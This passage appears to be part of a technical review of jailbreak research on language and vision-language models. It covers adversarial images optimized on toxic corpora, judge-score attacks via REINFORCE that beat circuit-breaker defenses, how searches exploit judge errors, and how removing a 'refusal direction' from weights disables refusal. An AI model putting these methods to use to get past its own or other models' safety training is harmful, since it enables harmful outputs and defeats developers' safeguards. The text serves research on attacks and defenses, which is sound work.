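1. The target did not reward compliance. The corpus held insults, with no instructions and no answers to instructions.
2. The image nevertheless increased compliance with instructions on other subjects.
3. To make the insults likely, the search had to overcome whatever makes the model refuse those instructions.
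4. Nothing else that the image did accounts for the extra compliance.

If all four hold, refusals on different subjects share a component that a single input can turn off, and the refusal direction is an obvious candidate.

The first premise is true by construction. The second holds for MiniGPT-4, but the attack weakened a refusal that was already weak, since the model gave harmful answers to half of the instructions about violence and crime when it saw an ordinary image. LLaVA had much more thorough safety training, but the test of toxic continuations gave it no instructions that it could refuse.

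The third premise is the most doubtful. During the search the model received an image and no request, and the natural response to that is something like a description of the picture. The search had to move the model from descriptions to insults, and it isn't clear that it had to overcome a refusal to do so. The loss is also a sum over tokens, and the model predicts each token of an insult given the earlier ones. Only the first few tokens require a switch from harmless to harmful text. For the rest, the search just has to make the model more likely to continue the insult.

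### A push toward toxic text

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, arguing that images of this kind mostly help a model continue text that is already toxic. They first gave InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 an ordinary image and wrote the start of the answer themselves. Almost none of the continuations were harmful after the least toxic openings, but about 20% were after the most toxic ones. So even without an attack, the models sometimes produce the kind of continuation that the corpus target optimizes for.

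They then optimized images on the same 66 sentences and had GPT-4o judge the answers. On LLaVA-1.5, harmful outputs rose from 27.9% to 53.4% on RealToxicityPrompts, but only from 9.2% to 15.9% on the requests in AdvBench, which rarely contain toxic language. This is what their explanation predicts. But on InstructBLIP, harmful outputs rose more on AdvBench (from 14.3% to 48.3%) than on RealToxicityPrompts (from 24.0% to 43.6%).

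The AdvBench result for InstructBLIP is hard to put down to toxic language. Perspective API flagged only 4.8% of the answers, so at least 43% were clear violations in GPT-4o's judgment without being worded abusively. With an ordinary image that share was at most 14%. (The size of the effect is uncertain, because another judge model, Llama Guard 3, already counted 62.1% of the answers as unsafe with the ordinary image.)

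The results for MiniGPT-4 support the same conclusion. The slightly altered image and the optimized text produced toxic continuations at almost equal rates, 53.6% and 54.8%, but the image produced harmful answers about violence and crime 80.0% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the text. A general push toward toxic text can't explain that difference. That explanation fits GPT-2 better. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the trigger for GPT-2 lies close to racist text in the model's embedding space, including racist text that was not part of the target.

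Kim and colleagues also tried a target that rewards switching from harmless to harmful text. They added harmless phrases to the corpus, each paired with a toxic word that the model should produce next. Success on AdvBench rose to 76.4% for InstructBLIP and 47.5% for LLaVA-1.5. This gives the third premise some support, since preventing that switch is roughly what refusal does. But Perspective API now flagged 43.5% of InstructBLIP's answers, so part of the increase probably came from answers that were abusive rather than helpful with the request.

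### Damage to the processing of the request

An optimized image might also prevent a refusal by interfering with how the model reads the instruction, so that the model no longer recognizes the request as harmful. This could explain the results on MiniGPT-4 only if the interference was partial and the model still picked up the topic, because Qi and colleagues counted an answer only when it contained the harmful content that the instruction asked for.

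Images can also suppress the refusal signal. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) replaced the harmful object in a picture with another object, while the accompanying instruction was still about the harmful one. In Qwen3-VL-32B, activity along the refusal direction almost disappeared. These pictures were not optimized on a corpus, but they show that the refusal signal may be missing because of what the model perceives, while the refusal mechanism itself is intact.

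Sometimes the damage is obvious from the answer. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) shows a case where Qwen-VL, given a harmful request and an image optimized by Qi and colleagues' method, responded by describing a panda.

Damage may also explain why the optimized text lowered the rate for violence and crime from 50.1% to 24.0%. However, the baseline included an ordinary image and the text attack did not, and removing an image can itself restore refusal. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of 63 prompts from a set of image jailbreaks when the image was included, and all of them when it was removed. Without an image, the rate may have been below 50.1% before the optimized text was added, in which case the text did less damage than the table suggests, or even increased compliance.

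### The greater freedom of image inputs

Qi and colleagues calculate that there are about $10^{362507}$ possible images of the size MiniGPT-4 accepts, compared with $10^{128}$ possible texts of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The vectors that come from an image also don't have to match those of any word, so an image can put the language model into states that no text produces. The safety training of Vicuna and Llama-2 covered only text, and the model may fail to refuse because its input is unlike anything in that training. In that case, we would learn little from the attack about how the model refuses an ordinary written request.

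When the researchers cleaned the unrestricted image with a diffusion model, which removes fine patterns and redraws the picture, toxic continuations fell from 66.0% to between 31% and 34%, about the rate for an ordinary image. This suggests that a strange picture alone is not enough to produce the effect. A more informative control would be an image optimized on 66 harmless sentences. If it increased compliance as much as the original, the content of the corpus would not matter, and the first step in the argument for a shared switch would fail.

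The text version of the attack is in principle the better test of the argument, because text avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It increased compliance only slightly, but this may be because the search method was weak. Qi and colleagues used AutoPrompt, which also did badly on exact strings. The text search took about 12 times as much computation as the image search and still ended with a higher loss. They warn that better text searches may narrow the gap between the text and image attacks.

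Most later repeats have also used images. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) attacked MiniGPT-4 with a gradient-free search and came within about four points of the original rates for the unrestricted image in all four categories. Li and colleagues used the 66 sentences on Qwen-VL and report a 68.8% success rate on AdvBench for the original method. That rate means little without the rate for an ordinary image, because MiniGPT-4 often complied with requests when shown one.

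Li and colleagues also propose that the attack works by drawing the model's attention away from the system message and formatting tokens at the start of the prompt. When they added terms to the target that encourage this shift, success rose to 94.4%. When they forced the attention back, success on a sample of 50 requests fell from 88% to 26%, although the intervention also shortened the model's answers. The experiment supports their explanation for an attack designed to shift attention, but an image optimized on the corpus alone may work differently.

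There is only old, narrow evidence that optimizing a text prompt to make a harmful corpus more likely also weakens refusal of unrelated requests. It comes mainly from one AutoPrompt attack on one 2023 model, and even there compliance fell in one of the four categories.

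## Scoring whole responses with a judge model

A weakness of affirmative prefixes and harmful corpora is that the attacker picks the text in advance, whether or not the model is likely to write it. Geisler and colleagues instead sampled the model's own responses, scored them with a judge model, and searched for prompts that raise the expected score. This roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 3 8B. Against circuit breaking, a defense that had limited the usual attack to a 2% success rate, they report 50%. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the new target, because the attack also uses more computation, sometimes starts from responses that had already worked, and in its main version optimizes scores from the same judge that later counts the successes.

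### The expected judge score

Let $R(y)$ be the judge's score for an answer $y$, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The target is the average score over the answers the model would give to prompt $a$:

$$J(a) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid a)}[R(y)] = \sum_y P(y \mid a)\, R(y)$$

$J(a)$ has the same form as the ideal target $S(a)$, but uses the judge's score instead of a yes-or-no test of whether the answer would satisfy the attacker. If the judge is well calibrated, so that 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are harmful, $J(a)$ equals the probability of a harmful answer. The target doesn't require any particular wording, and the judge scores the whole answer.

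Nobody can compute this sum either, but a search only needs to know which changes to the prompt would increase it. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992, estimates this from samples. It uses the fact that $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$:

$$\nabla_a J(a) = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_a P(y \mid a) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid a)}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_a \log P(y \mid a)\big]$$

With only a few samples this estimate is very noisy, so Geisler and colleagues compare each answer's score with the average of the others. For $K$ sampled answers, the search follows

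$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, \nabla_a \log P(y_i \mid a), \qquad w_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)$$

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Their weights are 0.8, −0.13, −0.27 and −0.4. The search makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely, and it pushes hardest against the one that scored 0. An answer gets a positive weight if it is more harmful than the average of the others in its batch. As the answers become more harmful, that average rises, so an answer that would have had a positive weight early in the search may get a negative one later.

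If every answer in a batch scores zero, as often happens with a model that nearly always refuses, all the weights are zero and give the search no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the average, which makes the search move away from all the answers in such a batch.

The affirmative prefix is a special case of this target. If we replace the samples with one fixed text $s$ and give it a score of 1 without running the judge, the expression above reduces to $\nabla_a \log P(s \mid a)$, the gradient of the prefix target. This is a biased estimate of $\nabla_a J$ because $s$ does not come from the model's own distribution. Drawing more samples would not remove the bias, since they would all be the same text.

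The attack that Geisler and colleagues actually ran falls between the two. Each step uses up to four answers: a starting response (usually the affirmative prefix), a random sample, the model's greedy answer, and a harmful answer from earlier in the search, if there was one. The starting response scores at least 0.5 regardless of the judge's output, so the attack still pulls the model toward agreement, especially at the beginning. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting loss is not strictly consistent.

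In one run on Llama 3 8B, traced step by step, the starting response at first became more likely. Then a random sample was harmful, and some steps later the greedy answer was too. After that, the starting response became less likely again. Its agreeing opening had helped the search find a harmful answer that the model was more likely to give.

They also added the four kinds of answer one at a time. The prefix alone succeeded on 35% of requests with Llama 3 8B. Adding a random sample and letting the model complete the prefix made almost no difference (34% to 36%). Success rose to 56% when the search could keep a harmful answer it had found, and to 73% when the greedy answer was added as well. Sampling from the model was not enough by itself, probably because nearly every early sample is a refusal.

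### Results on ordinary chat models

Geisler and colleagues tested both targets on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, using two search methods, GCG and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). PGD adjusts all the tokens of the adversarial text at once. The table gives the percentage of answers, generated with greedy decoding, that HarmBench's judge counted as harmful.

| Model | GCG, prefix | GCG, judge score | PGD, prefix | PGD, judge score |
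|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The judge score did better in all ten comparisons, although the five-point gain on Llama 2 with PGD could be noise. The doubling on Llama 3 occurred only with GCG. The prefix target already reached 57% on that model with PGD, so its weaker result with GCG was partly due to the search method.

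The earlier prompt for Gemma 1.1 7B made agreement likely but led to a harmless answer. It was nearly ideal by the prefix target, but a search using the judge's score would have moved away from it. In the paper's matching example, the search using the judge's score got a harmful answer.

Some of the successful answers began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. A search for an agreeing opening would have counted these prompts as failures. The paper doesn't report how common such answers were, but they show that a refusal in the first sentence does not guarantee a refusal in the rest of the answer.

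In other respects, the judge score is less informative than a prefix target about how refusal works. When a prefix attack succeeds, we can at least test whether the model complied because of how its response began. A successful judge-score attack shows that some prompt produces a harmful answer, but the target doesn't constrain how the prompt does so.

### Circuit breaking

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a model trained to refuse can still write harmful text once something gets it past the refusal. The paper's defense trains the model's internal states to break down when it processes harmful content.

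The training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let $r_0(x)$ be the original model's internal states on a text $x$ and $r(x)$ those of the model in training. On harmful text $x_h$ and ordinary text $x_o$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{break}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x_h),\, r_0(x_h))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \lVert r(x_o) - r_0(x_o) \rVert_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss turns the states on harmful text away from the original model's states on the same text. The second keeps the states on ordinary text where they were. When the defended model starts on a harmful answer, its output tends to become incoherent.

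The harmful training examples had to activate the states involved in writing harmful text rather than those involved in refusing. Zou and colleagues achieved this by deleting the harmful requests and keeping only the answers. They also included refusals in the ordinary text for Llama 3, so that the model would keep refusing what it already refused.

In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the defense cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and that of prefilling attacks from 84.9% to 3.3%. It hardly changed the model's score on a benchmark of ordinary conversation (8.05 before, 8.00 after). The prefilling result explains why the usual target does so badly here. A suffix that makes a harmful opening likely helps little if the defended model doesn't continue harmfully even when the attacker writes that opening.

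Geisler and colleagues had a 2% attack success rate with the prefix target on the same defense, close to the original figure. With the judge score and the same starting response, their success rate was 23%. A defense that tests as robust against one target may be robust only against that target. An earlier result also suggested this. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% by altering the model's input vectors directly, which an ordinary user cannot do.

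### How much of the gain comes from the target

The increase "from 2% to 50%" in the abstract of Geisler and colleagues' paper combines three changes. The researchers switched optimization targets, replaced the affirmative prefix with harmful answers from earlier successful attacks on the undefended Llama 3, and counted only the requests for which they had such an answer. Those requests are presumably the easier ones. If they are the 73% on which attacks using the judge score had succeeded against Llama 3, then 50% of them is about 37% of the full set, counting the rest as failures.

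The paper's appendix has a cleaner comparison, which uses the openings selected by the AdvPrefix method and varies the starting response and the target separately. All figures are percentages for GCG.

| Model | Starting response | Prefix target | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | usual prefix | 35 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | selected opening | 70 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | usual prefix | 2 | 23 |
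| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | selected opening | 14 | 48 |

On the undefended model, a better opening works nearly as well as the new target (70% against 73%), and switching to the judge score after that adds only 11 points. The doubling is therefore stronger evidence that "Sure, here is" is a bad target than that whole answers need to be scored. Against circuit breaking, however, the better opening alone reached only 14%, and the judge score more than tripled that. This fits the prefilling result, since the defense acts on what comes after the opening. The 48% is a better headline figure than the 50%, because it covers all the requests and doesn't depend on an earlier successful attack.

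The second possible explanation is extra computation. A step with the judge score took on average 9.4 times as long as an ordinary GCG step, because the model has to write several answers and the search has to evaluate much longer texts. To check this, Geisler and colleagues gave the prefix target ten times as many steps on Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared success at equal running time. On Llama 3, the judge score had a higher success rate at most running times. However, the comparison used only 50 requests, and success was measured by the judge whose score the attack was optimizing, so this is weaker evidence against the computation explanation than it seems.

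Another experiment on Llama 3 is more convincing. Geisler and colleagues replaced the changes that GCG's gradients propose with random ones, but picked the best candidate using the judge-score target. This version beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. GCG's original gradients also worked surprisingly well when the researchers used the judge-score target to pick the best candidate. So the advantage comes mostly from a better standard for choosing between prompts.

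The equal-time comparison did not include circuit breaking. More computation would probably not have helped the prefix target against this defense, given how little prefilling achieved. The defended model also often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of the answers counted as harmful may have been of little use to anyone, and whether they should count depends on the judge.

### The judges and their errors

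Besides the simple check for refusal phrases, three judges recur in this literature. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, describes them as follows:

- **HarmBench** supplies a classifier, fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, that reads a description of the harmful behavior and the answer, and outputs yes or no.
- **JailbreakBench** gives a general-purpose language model a set of instructions and asks for a single overall verdict.
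- **StrongREJECT** first checks for a refusal, which scores zero. It then rates other answers on how specific and how convincing they are, and combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. A smaller fine-tuned version also exists.

Zhu and colleagues checked all three judges against their 800 hand-labeled answers. The judges overestimated success rates by up to 30 percentage points. The largest error was on Gemma-2, where the estimated rate was nearly 40% and the true rate was about 10%, so at most about one in four answers flagged as successes could have been real ones.

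None of the judges mistook a direct refusal for a success. The errors came from incomplete and unfaithful answers. For example, both HarmBench and JailbreakBench flagged an answer that restated the request after "Sure, here is" and then stopped, while StrongREJECT gave it only 0.13. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers built these judges around older models, which mostly either refused or complied. Llama-2 still behaves like that, and on its answers all three judges agreed with the human labels at least 93% of the time. On Gemma-2, which usually agrees and then writes something harmless, agreement was between 76% and 82.5%. (For HarmBench and JailbreakBench, even those figures are slightly too high to fit a 30-point overestimate, so they may come from a different mix of answers.)

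StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the three, with 89.3% agreement on average. The researchers chose its cutoff to give the best result on this same set of answers, which helped its score. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced it, also found it closer to human scores than earlier judges, and found that every earlier judge except HarmBench was badly inaccurate on at least one type of jailbreak.

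HarmBench did better in Mu's own measurements. On 400 labeled answers from Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, HarmBench agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. But Mu counted partial successes as successes, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted incomplete answers as failures. JailbreakBench did worse, particularly on a second set of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini that contained no refusals. It agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time there, mostly because the set contained many failures, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were real successes.

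Judges also miss real jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a combination of three automated evaluators with 600 human labels, on answers from models including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evaluators agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time and rarely raised false alarms, but they missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. A success rate measured this way would probably be too low.

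These errors make the results for the two targets harder to compare. HarmBench's judge too readily counts incomplete and unfaithful answers as successes. The prefix target often produces such answers, so the judge may have counted too many successes for the prefix attacks. In that case, the true gain from switching to the judge score would be larger than reported. The judge-score attacks have a different problem because they search for whatever this particular judge scores highly.

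### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

Let $h(y)$ be 1 if an answer would really satisfy the attacker and 0 otherwise, and let $e(y) = R(y) - h(y)$ be the judge's error. The target then splits into two parts:

$$J(a) = S(a) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid a)}[e(y)]$$

A search that maximizes $J$ can do so by increasing either part. On a model that complies easily, real harmful answers are easier to find. But if no prompt the search can reach produces a harmful answer, $S$ is always zero, and the search can raise $J$ only by finding harmless answers that the judge scores as harmful. The risk of exploiting the judge is therefore greatest on the most robust models, for which evaluators most need an accurate score.

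An attack can exploit a judge's errors without using gradients. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and an attack tries 100 variations of a prompt, stopping at the first flagged answer. If the errors are independent and the model never produces a harmful answer, the chance of a false success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's faults affect their target, but report no systematic problems in a random selection of successful attacks. Some of these successes are doubtful. Gemma 1.1 2B responded to a request for help with illegal downloads by advising the user to look for legal content and avoid copyrighted files. Gemma 1.1 7B wrote an allegory about a butterfly when asked for a graphic description of an animal being dismembered. The paper prints only the first lines of most answers, so the rest of the answer about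 downloads may have been more harmful.

The PGD experiments provide a better test because one HarmBench judge guided the search and a different one counted the successes. The table averages the paper's results over the five models, in percent. "Short" answers are the length used in the search, and "long" answers are the full ones from the main results.

| Target | Short, judge used in the search | Short, second judge | Long, second judge |
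|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 56.2 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| Judge score | 74.4 | 61.8 | 70.2 |

With the second judge, the rate fell by 3 points for the prefix target and by 12.6 points for the judge score. The change of judge was the same for both targets, so the larger drop for the judge score suggests that the search had fitted to the first judge. On Llama 3, the judge score lost its advantage for short answers, with a rate of 48% under the second judge compared with 55% for the prefix.

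Most of the advantage returned with long answers. Some of the short answers may have ended before reaching harmful content that the second judge would have counted. The gain from the new target appears to be real, though scores from the judge used in the search overstate it. This check does not cover the GCG results, including those against circuit breaking, which used the same judge for both the search and the final scoring.

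*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested the GCG version with human labels and classes it as "explicit judge hacking", though it notes that nobody designed the attack for that purpose. Using answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the paper measured how often another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer above a harmless one. JailJudge did so 64% of the time for the prefix attack and 48% for the judge-score attack, where guessing would give 50%. Harmful and harmless answers were harder to tell apart when the attack optimized a judge's score, which is what we would expect if it exploited the judge. But the test covered only one judge and one model, and people labeled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This lowers the figures for every attack because it removes most plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

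The same filter also limits the paper's finding that people did not judge answers more harmful as the optimization went on. The sample included answers from early in a search only if they had already got past refusal. The finding therefore suggests that these attacks mainly overcome refusal and do little to make the content worse afterward.

The audit's clearest case of exploitation is Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to the spelling of a request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful. In the comparison that the paper highlights, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

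Adding more judges has limited benefit because an extra judge catches only the mistakes that the others don't share. On several requests in the audit, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. The two judges in the PGD experiment both came from HarmBench, so they may share mistakes too.

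## The refusal direction and whether there is only one

Attacks on the prompt give only indirect evidence about refusal, but with an open model, a researcher can change the residual stream directly. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 chat models and found a direction in each that strongly affects refusal. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Later studies mostly agree about this effect, but they have also found other directions that control refusal and newer models that keep refusing after losing a single direction.

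### Subtracting two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, where the model is about to begin its answer. For a given layer and token position, let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average vector over the harmful instructions and $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ the average over the harmless ones. The candidate direction is the difference:

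$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu} - \boldsymbol{\nu}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}$$

Averaging cancels most of the variation among instructions within each set, but it keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, not just harm. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench and similar collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the two sets also differ in subject and style.

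Each pairing of layer and template token gives a different candidate direction. The researchers tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that best controlled the model's refusals without much changing its answers to harmless requests. They excluded the last layers, where a direction might work only by blocking the word "I", which opens many refusals.

The two interventions on a residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ are

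$$\text{addition: } \ \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } \ \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

The number $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along the direction, and removal subtracts that component. The direction is added at one layer but removed at every layer, because otherwise a later layer could write the component back.

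Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with a harmful average of $(5, 3)$ and a harmless average of $(1, 0)$. Then $\mathbf{r} = (4, 3)$, its length is 5, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.8, 0.6)$. A harmful request at $(6, 2)$ has a component of $0.8 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 2 = 6$ along the direction. Removal gives

$$(6, 2) - 6 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, -1.6)$$

which has a component of zero and is otherwise unchanged. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to a harmless request at $(1, 1)$ gives $(5, 4)$ and raises its component from 1.4 to 6.4, which is more than the harmful request had.

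### Four claims about the direction

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

- **Sufficiency.** Changing this one direction is enough to change whether the model refuses. Addition tests this most directly, since it makes a model refuse where it otherwise would not.
- **Necessity.** The model cannot refuse without this direction. Removal tests this, and every refusal that survives removal counts against it.
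- **Uniqueness.** No other direction has the same effect. Testing this requires a search for other directions.
- **Normal use.** The unmodified model refuses by means of this direction. Neither intervention shows this alone, because both put the network into states that it may never reach when it runs normally.

Arditi and colleagues argue that the refusal direction they found is sufficient and necessary for refusal. They describe the work as an existence proof, although their paper's title is easy to read as a claim that the direction is unique.

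### The thirteen models

The models were chat versions of Qwen (1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B), Yi (6B and 34B), Gemma (2B and 7B), Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and Llama-3 (8B and 70B). Before modification, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models gave answers that a judge model, Llama Guard 2, labeled unsafe.

When the researchers added the direction on 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The strength of the effect varied by model. On the instructions used to select the direction, the average log-odds of opening with a refusal after addition were 6.9 for Gemma 7B but only 0.1, close to even odds, for Llama-3 70B.

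The yoga answer also raises a question about what the direction represents. Gemma did not just produce the words of a refusal, but gave a reason, and the reason was harm. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. (Other researchers have since looked for a separate harmfulness direction.)

Removing the direction would be weak evidence if it simply damaged the model, so Arditi and colleagues compared scores on general tests before and after. The average drop was less than 1%, though Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, was the only test on which all 13 models scored worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of its questions are close to those a chat model would refuse, so the drop may come from weaker refusal rather than general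 damage.

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also make the loss of refusal permanent.

### Llama-2 and its system message

Arditi and colleagues also tested permanently modified models, which behave just like models with the direction removed at run time. They used 159 standard requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system message. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

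| Model | With system message | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

When the refusal direction was removed and there was no system message, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to four in five requests, so removing one direction was enough to change its behavior. When the system message was added, the model gave no harmful answer to 77.4% of requests, even though the direction was still removed. Some of these responses may have been harmless attempts to comply, but if most were refusals, the direction isn't necessary for refusal in this setting.

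The wording of the default system messages does not seem to explain the difference between Llama-2 and Qwen. Llama-2's message tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. When the researchers gave Llama-2's message to the modified Qwen models, success fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B. Across 12 different system messages, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to an average of 30.0% of requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 is more responsive to system messages in general.

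If so, Llama-2 may have two routes to a refusal: it can recognize a harmful request as the kind it learned to refuse, or it can follow an instruction not to write harmful content, much as it would follow an instruction to answer in French. The second route would probably not show up in the averages, because the templates the paper lists for this step contain no system message. Nobody seems to have computed the direction again with the system message in place. If removing that new direction stopped the remaining refusals, Llama-2 would still depend on one direction in each setting, but the two directions would differ.

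### Larger models and models that reason first

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found more generally that removing a single direction does not always stop refusal. He trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by their residual stream vectors, and took the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The training data paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure, in four languages, so subject and style should matter less than in the 2024 data. The table gives the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that the models answered after one, three or five directions were removed, with the difference of means for comparison.

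| Model | Unmodified | Difference of means | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

On Qwen 3 8B, removing the difference-of-means direction left refusal almost intact, while removing three of Winninger's directions made the model give harmful answers to most requests. On the 14B model, removing even five had a limited effect. Removing up to ten random directions did not change refusal in either model, so the effect on the 8B model is not just due to disturbing the network. On the 1.7B model, however, removing random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so general damage may explain at least part of the high figures for that model.

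When Winninger added the first direction and the extra ones to Qwen 3 8B on harmless requests, only the first clearly caused refusals. The second caused some before the output turned to nonsense, and the others had no meaningful effect. The extra directions may carry information that refusal needs but that can't trigger it alone, such as the topic of a request. Alternatively, the first direction may be a slightly wrong estimate of the true one, and the others may remove what it missed. Winninger also thinks a mistake in his implementation is possible.

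Winninger attributes the need for several directions to model size, but removing one direction had a far greater effect on Qwen 2.5 7B than on Qwen 3 8B, which is only slightly larger. It may matter more that Qwen 3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Winninger took his vectors from the end of the prompt, which may be thousands of tokens before the refusal.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this more directly on Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled five reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts, and five answers for each text. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same reasoning, so the prompt alone did not fully determine whether the models would refuse. In one of the distilled models, the first sentence of the reasoning could be enough to determine it.

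The researchers then computed directions from the end of the prompt and from the reasoning itself. Removing these directions made all four models comply with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in the chat models of 2024. It also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5–30%. A single direction still affects refusal in these models, but it is harder to separate from everything else the model does.

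### Cones of refusal directions

The best-known challenge to the idea of a single refusal direction comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They specified how a refusal direction should behave and used gradients to search for vectors that behave that way, rather than subtracting averages. Adding more of the vector should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

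On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing a single direction found this way suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference of means. The resulting drop in TruthfulQA performance was about 40% smaller on average. At least part of the drop from removing the difference of means must therefore come from something in it that refusal doesn't need.

The researchers then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. Given vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ at right angles to each other, the cone they span is

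$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \ : \ \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

The researchers wanted to find a cone in which every direction controls refusal. In two dimensions, such a cone is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time, and found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried. As the number of dimensions grew, the worst directions became much less effective, especially in the smaller models.

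These cones show that many different vectors control refusal, so the refusal direction is not literally unique, but they do not show that the model has several mechanisms for refusing. In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose the model refuses exactly when the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.8, 0.6)$ is greater than 5. It refuses the harmful request at $(6, 2)$, which has a component of 6. Removing the horizontal axis gives $(0, 2)$, with a component of 1.2, and removing the vertical axis gives $(6, 0)$, with a component of 4.8. Either change stops the refusal, and so does removing any direction between the two axes. Adding enough of either axis to a harmless request would also cause a refusal. An experimenter would therefore find a two-dimensional cone, even though this model has only one refusal direction by construction.

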